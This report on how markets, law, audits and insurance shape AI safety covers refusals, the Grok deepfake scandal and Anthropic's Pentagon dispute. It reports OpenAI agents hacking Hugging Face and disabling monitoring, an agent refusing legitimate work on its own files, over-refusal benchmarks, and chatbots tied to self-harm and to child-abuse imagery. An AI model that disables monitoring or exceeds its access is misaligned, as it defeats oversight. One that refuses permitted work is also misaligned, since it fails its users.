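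Among the measures that developers call safety, the government penalizes only those that limit the government itself. A developer that keeps government data separate from everyone else's meets a condition of sale, while one that trains its model to refuse mass surveillance even where the law allows it may lose the contract. Refusing to help terrorists make a biological weapon should not lose either developer the contract, because no lawful government use requires such help.

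### Whether audits change anything

Inspections can make workplaces safer. In 2012 Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for safety inspections with similar ones that it hadn't picked. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses. The inspectors worked for the government, looked at the actual hazards and could fine the employer.

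Private audits have been less reliable when the company being audited chooses the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which normally hired their own environmental auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

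A company can hold a certificate for its management system while selling a dangerous product. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was secretly filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, because an auditor may review a developer's procedures without ever testing the model.

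The closest AI precedent is discouraging too. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish independent bias audits every year. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and employers could decide whether the law covered their tools. Enforcement was weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

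Today's certificates probably improve AI vendors' security, since a company has to control access to its systems for months to pass a SOC 2 audit honestly. They are unlikely to change how models behave, because the auditors rarely test that and the vendors choose the auditors. FDA authorization and the AI Office's power to evaluate models are more promising, as long as the regulators have enough skilled staff to use them.

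In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a safety plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the companies pick and pay the auditors, the experiment in Gujarat suggests that the reports will be too favourable. The government could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself, or by refusing to buy models from a developer that fails an audit.

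## Liability, indemnities and insurance

If an audit misses a fault that later hurts someone, a court may make a company pay damages. The financial incentive this creates for safety depends on the expected yearly legal cost, p × q × D, where p is the yearly probability that a system causes a certain harm, q is the probability that a court then holds the company liable, and D is the damages.

Suppose a system has a 2% chance each year of causing $40 million of harm, and a court would make the company pay for all of it one time in four. The company's expected cost is 0.02 × 0.25 × $40 million, or $200,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of harm saves the company $100,000 a year but prevents $400,000 of expected harm. If the safeguard cost $150,000 a year, the company would lose money by installing it. Legal fees slightly narrow the gap between the company's saving and the harm prevented,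 because the company pays them even when it wins.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998) showed in *Punitive Damages* that courts could close the gap by setting damages at the harm divided by q. Here damages would be $160 million, and the expected cost would equal the full expected harm. American courts sometimes award extra damages as punishment, but they don't usually calculate them this way.

The legal rule also affects which precautions pay. Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a safeguard can lower both p and q, though it lowers q only if the court would think to ask about it. Under strict product liability, victims must show that a defect caused the harm but don't have to prove carelessness, so a safeguard helps mainly by preventing harm.

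| Mechanism | Probability of harm (p) | Probability of liability (q) | Cost if liable (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working safeguard | Lower | Lower, if the rule is negligence | Lower, if it limits the harm |
| Strict product liability | No direct effect | Higher | No direct effect |
| Lawsuits by states | No direct effect | Higher, especially for small or scattered harms | Can add penalties and surrendered profits |
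| Indemnity | No direct effect | No direct effect | Moves from customer to seller |
| Insurance | Lower, if the insurer demands safeguards | No direct effect | Moves to the insurer, in return for a premium |

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known case against a deployer involved a small claim. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on their ticket. According to another page of the site, they couldn't, and the airline refused him a refund.

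In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot's link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

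In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which made the claim easier to prove, but the airline owed only C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. If a chatbot misled 1,000 customers a year in this way, they would lose about C$650,000. If 1% of them went to the tribunal and won the same amount, the airline would pay about C$8,000. Avoiding those small claims would not by itself repay a C$50,000 safeguard.

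The decision doesn't bind other courts, though its reasoning would apply just as well to a chatbot built on Claude or GPT. The tribunal didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Developers face much larger claims from families who say that chatbots encouraged relatives to harm themselves. One of the first cases concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

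In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies admitted no liability and disclosed no terms, so other developers learned little about q or D. But Character.AI had already announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18. The lawsuits and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, probably contributed to that decision.

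The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, brought the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Causation may be the hardest thing for families to prove, because many people who harm themselves were already at risk.

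In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more cases and that the litigation could last years. By December there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

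The two sides disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. Courts have typically treated software that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

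One ruling could therefore change q in every case. If damages averaged $5 million and the ruling raised q from 20% to 50%, the expected cost of 33 cases would rise from $33 million to about $83 million. A developer earning at Anthropic's third-quarter rate takes in that much in about 11 hours, so the money alone might not change how it builds its models. It would be more likely to do so if there were thousands of cases or if courts awarded punitive damages.

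Other suits concern harm to people who never used the chatbot. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts widely accept that argument, developers will pay for few of the harms that users inflict on others.

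### Lawsuits by states

A state can sue over harms that are too small or too scattered for individuals to pursue. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026 and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a court counted each of 50,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $500 million, even if each user had lost very little.

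Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The states' examples include its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. Such suits make it more expensive to publish a safety policy and not follow it. Buyers could then trust safety claims more, though developers might respond by promising less.

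California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A year before the suit, he had been "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to concerns about children (Insurance Journal, 2025).

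Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta, the state's attorney general, accuses the company of deception and creating a public nuisance. In the case, which is only weeks old, the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

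Taking away profits could discourage skimping even when the victim's losses are small, because D would depend on what the company gained. It still wouldn't deter a company that expected to escape liability. A company that gained $100 million by skipping a safeguard, with a 30% chance of having to hand it over, would keep $70 million on average.

Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including a report that its agents had disabled monitoring. A developer that looks for faults and publishes them can therefore raise q by creating evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to avoid safety research. Courts could weaken this incentive by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself.

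### What sellers promise to pay for

A deployer that fears a lawsuit can ask its AI vendor for an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover losses from certain claims. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September 2023. Google followed in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. The promise may have reassured buyers' lawyers, but it set Microsoft apart for only about a month.

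All four mainly cover copyright and other intellectual property claims by third parties. The table gives the main standard terms for business customers as of 2025. Vendors revise them often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

| Seller | What the indemnity covers | Condition about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Output of paid Copilot products and of OpenAI models on its Azure cloud | Customers must leave filters on; those who build their own applications must also add required protections and test them |
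| OpenAI | The service, its training data and its output | No cover for output if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filters, citations or safety features |
| Google | Training data, and the output of listed products | No cover for output if the customer disabled or ignored filters, citations or instructions |
| Anthropic | Paid use of the service, its training data and its output | No specific clause about filters, but the customer must follow the terms of use |

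The condition about filters is sensible because a customer with full cover would otherwise have little reason to keep a filter that sometimes blocked useful text. If the customer loses its cover by switching the filter off, it has to weigh the blocked text against bearing the whole risk of a lawsuit.

Like a warranty, an indemnity is evidence of a seller's confidence only if it would cost the seller of a worse product more. Copyright indemnities provide weak evidence of this kind. A seller whose model often copies protected text should expect more claims, so offering an indemnity suggests that all four sellers think their filters work reasonably well. But because all four offer one, buyers can't use it to choose among them.

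The indemnity may also cost developers little and serve mainly as advertising, because authors and publishers have mostly sued developers rather than their customers. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books it had collected, and it would have faced that case even if it had promised its customers nothing.

The gaps in these indemnities matter more for safety. None of the four standard indemnities would have reimbursed Air Canada for its chatbot's mistake or a lawyer for a penalty for citing invented cases. Software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's other liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $3 million through a model's errors could recover no more than about $200,000, and only if it proved that the vendor broke the contract.

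Sellers may refuse to cover such errors because they doubt their models, or because customers decide how to use the models. Buyers would learn much more about reliability from a promise to cover errors on a specified task, with agreed instructions and checks, than from a copyright indemnity.

### How an insurer could reward a safeguard

Insurance can turn a rare loss into a yearly bill that managers notice. An insurer charges the expected loss plus an extra amount, called a loading, for its expenses, its profit and the risk that claims exceed the forecast.

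Suppose a deployer has a 4% chance each year of a $500,000 claim. The expected loss is $20,000, and with a loading of 40%, the premium is $28,000. A safeguard that halves the chance of a claim cuts the expected loss to $10,000 and the premium to $14,000. The safeguard pays for itself if it costs less than the $14,000 a year it saves in premiums, even if the deployer would never have had a claim.

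But the insurer has to believe that the safeguard works. If half of its customers had the safeguard and the insurer couldn't tell which, it would base every premium on the average expected loss of $15,000 and charge everyone $21,000. Careful customers would save nothing, and some would probably cancel. This is Akerlof's problem again, with the insurer as the badly informed party.

Claims data could solve the problem but would accumulate slowly. Telling a 2% annual claim rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,100 customer-years of cover with the safeguard and 1,100 without, the same as the number of letters needed from each model in the earlier trial. With 100 customers in each group, that would take 11 years, and developers would have replaced the models many times by then.

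An insurer can give a safeguard partial credit until it has enough data. If it gave the safeguard's apparent benefit a weight of 20%, it would lower its estimate of the expected loss by $2,000 instead of $10,000, and the premium would fall by only $2,800. That reduction would no longer cover the cost of a $5,000 safeguard, even though the safeguard prevented $10,000 in expected losses.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

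Many businesses were already insured against some AI claims because their general policies didn't mention AI. Insurers began to change this in late 2025. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

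In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time.

Even with an exclusion, the deployer has a reason to be careful. In the example above, an uninsured deployer bears the $20,000 expected loss itself, so the safeguard still saves it $10,000 a year. But the deployer loses an insurer that might have inspected its systems, and a small company could go bankrupt after one claim. Some deployers will respond by using AI for less risky work or by asking their vendors for wider indemnities.

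Specialist policies offer a more direct reward for safety. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It tests a system and then covers losses if performance falls below an agreed level. In April 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a similar policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting losses.

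The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million of funding, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. Independent auditors check agents against the standard, and the agents are tested for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. American fire insurers did something similar when they backed Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods.

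Insurers have a better reason to test AI systems honestly than auditors paid by the developer, because insurers lose money if they approve a bad system. The incentive is weaker when the company doing the testing earns a commission and passes the claims to other insurers, although those insurers would eventually stop backing it if it approved bad systems.

These companies all say that their tests affect whether they offer cover and on what terms. Premiums therefore probably vary with tested safety, but none of the companies seems to have published prices showing how large the discount is. A buyer can't easily find out whether halving a model's error rate would cut the premium by 5% or 50%.

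Insurance against hacking and data breaches is a useful precedent. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) studied documents that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers used flat rates, others considered a company's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted the price for particular security controls. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor login as a minimum standard, like those in buyers' security questionnaires.

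### When everyone claims at once

Insurers can predict their total losses well when claims are independent. If 1,000 customers each have a 4% chance a year of a $500,000 claim, the insurer expects 40 claims a year and will seldom have more than 55. A premium of $28,000 per customer would pay for 56 claims, before expenses.

Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and the only danger is a 4% chance each year of a faulty update that harms them all. The average loss is still $20 million a year, but in a year with a faulty update the insurer owes $500 million. It would need about $470 million in reserve. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, each customer's premium rises by $47,000, to $75,000.

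A safeguard that halves the chance of the faulty update still saves each customer $14,000. But the worst year is as bad as before, so the insurer needs the same reserve and the premium falls by only 19%. Many customers would go without cover at such prices, and then there would be no premium discount for the safeguard.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. The CrowdStrike outage in 2024 caused losses at many companies at once. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that it cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that.

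Developers are the hardest customers to insure, because a fault in their model can affect everyone who uses it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the case about pirated books.

Nolan reported that Anthropic went further in its prospectus, warning that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it fits what insurers have said about AI providers.

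A policy limit removes most of the reward for preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, far more than it could afford to pay. The insurer's expected loss is $300,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but if the insurer charges 40% more than its expected loss, the premium would fall by only $210,000.

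## Refusals and the market for less restricted AI

A developer that fears lawsuits can train its models to refuse more requests, but most of the people a stricter model turns away have done nothing wrong. A model can't see what a user intends, so in effect it estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and refuses if the estimate is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

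Suppose a developer receives a million requests a day, each from a different customer, and one in 1,000 is harmful. Here is what three invented settings would do with the 1,000 harmful requests and the 999,000 harmless ones:

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmless refusals per harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 800 (80%) | 999 (0.1%) | 1.2 |
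| Middle | 950 (95%) | 9,990 (1%) | 10.5 |
| Strict | 990 (99%) | 49,950 (5%) | 50 |

The middle setting turns away more than ten legitimate customers for each harmful request it stops, although it sounds very accurate. Harmless requests are so common that even a 1% error rate on them produces thousands of mistakes.

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one is worse than it looks from the last column. It stops only 40 more harmful requests and refuses 39,960 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. If each mistaken refusal costs the developer 10 cents in lost business, stopping one more harmful request costs about $100. Leaving aside the inconvenience to customers, the move is worth it if those harmful requests would do more than $100 of damage on average. But a developer that expects to pay for only a quarter of the damage will choose the strict setting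 only if the average is above $400.

### Measuring over-refusal

One of the first tests of over-refusal was *XSTest* (2023), which asked models safe questions that resembled unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Several leading models refused many of them, apparently because they reacted to particular words. Meta's Llama 2 called the question of how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful".

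OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues released in 2024, extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Most developers therefore seem to have chosen different thresholds for refusal, and few seem to have made their models much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

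These tests now do little to distinguish newer models from one another. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the classic sets in August and found the sets "close to saturated".

But models can still refuse far too much in specialised fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology prompts 91.7% of the time. The test included only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, so the rate on other biology questions could be quite different. Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon refused almost none of the prompts in the same test, even the borderline ones. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers framed the prompts. Under one framing, the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro rose from 0.6% to 86.7%.

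Over-refusal can also make an agent unreliable. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of how well agents do AI research, found in April that Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for someone else's code, refused to change them until it had checked for malware, and got nothing done. Rare refusals add up over long tasks, just as errors do. An agent with a 0.5% chance of wrongly refusing at each step would abandon about 22% of 50-step jobs.

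### OpenAI's safe partial answers

Developers can train a model to give partial, safe help instead of either answering fully or refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could. They asked o3, an earlier model, for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance in two different ways. o3 fully answered the version worded like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the engineering version, but it pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

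The training method scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. Suppose a full answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general advice.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on other requests. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the two differed in many ways besides safety training. Human reviewers who compared GPT-5's and o3's answers to prompts about illegal activity found GPT-5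 more helpful 56% of the time and o3 32%.

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

This is good evidence that a developer can refuse less without making its model less safe, but weaker evidence that doing so pays. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose by more than a point for malicious requests but only slightly for harmless ones, which are what most paying customers send. Some honest users probably got the larger improvement too, because OpenAI's classifier tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious. Yuan and colleagues didn't measure whether the change brought in or kept customers. Other researchers have also been training models to explain themselves and suggest safer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER*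 (2026).

### Who wants fewer restrictions

Many professionals have ordinary reasons for requests that look dangerous. A security researcher may need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real, a doctor may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and a novelist may want to write a convincing poisoning. Developers can serve these people without changing their rules by judging requests more accurately or by checking who is asking.

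Vetting helps because it lowers the share of requests that are harmful. If only one in 100,000 requests from vetted security professionals were harmful, the middle setting would refuse about 1,050 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped, so a developer could reasonably loosen it for them. Anthropic and OpenAI do roughly this when they reserve their strongest cybersecurity abilities for approved users. Novelists are harder to vet because they may have no employer or licence to show.

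Other people object to the rules themselves. Some adults want erotic stories or a companion that flirts with them, and large developers have often restricted both. Others mainly dislike being lectured, and a developer can satisfy them with almost no loss of safety by training its model to decline without moralizing. People with harmful aims want dangerous content, so a developer can't satisfy them without making its model less safe.

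### The size of the market

Among large developers, Elon Musk's xAI has gone furthest in selling less restricted AI. It promoted Grok as a chatbot that answers questions that other chatbots don't, and in 2025 it added flirtatious animated companions and a "Spicy" setting for images.

Grok's app earned about $79 million in its first 12 months of charging users, according to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*. ChatGPT's app earned about $80 million in its first year. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate that Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in a year. But Google's Gemini gained 10.5 percentage points over the same period without Grok's permissive image. Grok also benefited from being built into X, Musk's social network, and many of its users may never have wanted its sexual features.

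Businesses have shown much less interest. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, told investors that it had a "limited number of customers for our AI products" compared with some competitors. Ramp's payment data are consistent with this, placing xAI a distant third in October.

Companion apps are a small business compared with the large AI developers. In 2025 Appfigures estimated that the apps would earn about $120 million that year, about as much as Anthropic took in every 16 hours in the third quarter of 2026. The estimate includes apps that have nothing to do with sex, but it leaves out websites, where much of the explicit material is probably sold because the app stores restrict it.

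OpenAI evidently saw some demand too. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company later postponed the change into 2026. The announcement didn't indicate how many people would pay for it.

Anyone with a good enough computer can also run an unrestricted model for free. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a study that found 8,608 models with weakened or missing safeguards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. They complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, and 5% of the producers made 60% of them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal use, gathered 17,104 possibly uncensored models from the same site. These counts don't measure how many people use the models.

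The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, though it raises concerns about highly motivated criminals. But users don't need that skill once someone else has uploaded an altered copy of the model. The original developer earns nothing from these copies, and their availability limits what any company can charge for a model whose only advantage is fewer restrictions.

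### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, Grok gained a feature for editing images on X. Users soon found that it would undress people in photographs, including children. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. Indicator cited a CNN report that, at a meeting shortly before the abuse began, Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation.

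Governments reacted within weeks. Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported on 12 January, in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, that the two countries were the first to block Grok. Both later restored access. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would stop undressing real people, according to Kapoor (2026) in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, according to The Herald (2026), and authorities in Britain, Canada, Brazil and California opened their own.

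The scandal doesn't seem to have driven users away at first. Aigazine reports estimates that Grok's monthly users rose from 47 million in December to 60 million in January, and its downloads from 11 million to 16 million. Another firm put January's downloads above 20 million. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Musk praised the growth in X's users at the time. But January was Grok's fourth month of growth in a row, so the image feature can't explain all of the growth.

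By April, Grok downloads had fallen nearly 60% from their January peak, to about 8.3 million. Social Media Today suggests that people lost interest after X limited some of Grok's functions to paying users. If so, many newcomers had come for the images and left because xAI tightened its safeguards. Disgust may have put off others, but download figures can't separate the two causes.

The legal costs could outlast the gain in users. In May SpaceX disclosed that it had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images (Zeff and Dave, 2026, *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*). In August the figure was $354 million (MLex, 2026, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*). That covers all of SpaceX's litigation, and the company didn't say how much was for Grok. If more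 than 22% was, the images will have cost more than Grok's app earned in its first year of charging users, though Grok also makes money outside the app.

SpaceX also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. American lawmakers had asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. Removal would probably have hurt the business far more than losing access to Malaysia and Indonesia for a few weeks.

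In November, Oregon and Virginia sued too. Virginia alleges that SpaceX saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in letting users make such images. The company replied that abusers had deliberately bypassed its safeguards and that it had acted promptly, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026). But *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women in June, months after xAI promised to fix the problem. Both cases were unresolved in early December, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

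The image feature probably lost xAI money, since the extra users seem to have been mostly temporary. Grok's wider reputation for permissiveness may still have been profitable. Most of the harm fell on women and girls who had never used Grok, so xAI had little commercial reason to prevent it until governments intervened.

### Better safeguards or weaker ones

Suppose the developer in the first example announces that it has cut mistaken refusals by 90%. Its honest customers would notice the same improvement however it did this. It may have switched from the middle setting to the lenient one, which lets through another 150 harmful requests a day. Or it may have built a better classifier that still stops 950 harmful requests but refuses only 999 harmless ones.

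A low refusal rate alone, like those of the Mistral and DeepSeek models in *RefusalBench*, could mean good judgement or no safeguards. To tell which, a buyer also needs to know how many harmful requests the model answers. OpenAI measured both unnecessary refusals and harmful answers when it compared GPT-5 with o3, so it could show that GPT-5 was safer as well as more helpful.

Sometimes a developer has its model refuse fewer requests because it has changed its mind about what counts as harmful. For example, it can let adults read erotic fiction without a better classifier and without necessarily putting anyone in danger. The effect on the product's safety depends mainly on how well the developer keeps children out and stops users from sexualizing real people.

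The lenient setting costs nothing to install, while a better classifier takes months of research, so a developer that worried only about customers' complaints would choose the lenient setting. A developer has a financial reason to build the classifier only if it expects to pay for enough of the harm from those 150 extra requests a day.

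## Safety as a brand and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A developer may also build the better classifier to gain a reputation for being careful, which can earn money even if no customer ever sees how well the classifier works. Anthropic has tied its name to safety more closely than any other large developer, and its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of what such a reputation earns and costs.

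### How a safety reputation could earn money

Buyers can't inspect most of what a developer does to protect data or stop misuse, so they may rely on the company's reputation. Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model. It thinks an ordinary vendor has a 3% chance each year of a hidden security fault that would cost the bank $1 million, and a vendor known for caution has a 2% chance. The cautious vendor's reputation is then worth $10,000 a year to the bank, or 5% of the contract, even if the bank's estimates are wrong.

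Reputation can also decide a sale when products are hard to tell apart. A company that finds two coding tools equally good and equally priced may pick the one from the developer it trusts, even if it wouldn't pay extra for trust.

A reputation for safety may also make hiring easier. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were gaining value, so we can't tell how many engineers came because of safety.

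Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract enterprises, and that a lapse could therefore hurt it disproportionately.

Anthropic could lose more customers than a rival after a serious safety lapse, even though a good reputation earns a company the benefit of the doubt. Suppose buyers are 90% sure that Anthropic is careful and 50% sure that a rival is. Suppose also that careful companies have a serious lapse in 5% of years and careless ones in 20%. If both companies have a lapse, buyers should lower their confidence to about 69% for Anthropic and 20% for the rival. Anthropic is still more trusted, but customers who insist on 80% confidence will now leave it, while the rival had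 no such customers to begin with.

### How competitors present safety

Anthropic's competitors also advertise safety, but make it a smaller part of their image. OpenAI says its mission is to make sure very capable AI benefits all of humanity, and has long argued that releasing models gradually gives society time to adapt. Google describes its approach as "bold and responsible". Microsoft mostly appeals to trust by promising customers security, privacy and protection from copyright claims.

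In February 2025, Google also removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project.

Announcements can be a poor guide to which company is more cautious. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, while Anthropic promised fewer interventions. Axios found OpenAI more sober about safety than Anthropic at the time. Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, so both companies had reasons to depart from their usual tone.

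### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop its restrictions on military customers and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

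Anthropic's reasons were partly about reliability. Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and Anthropic thought existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

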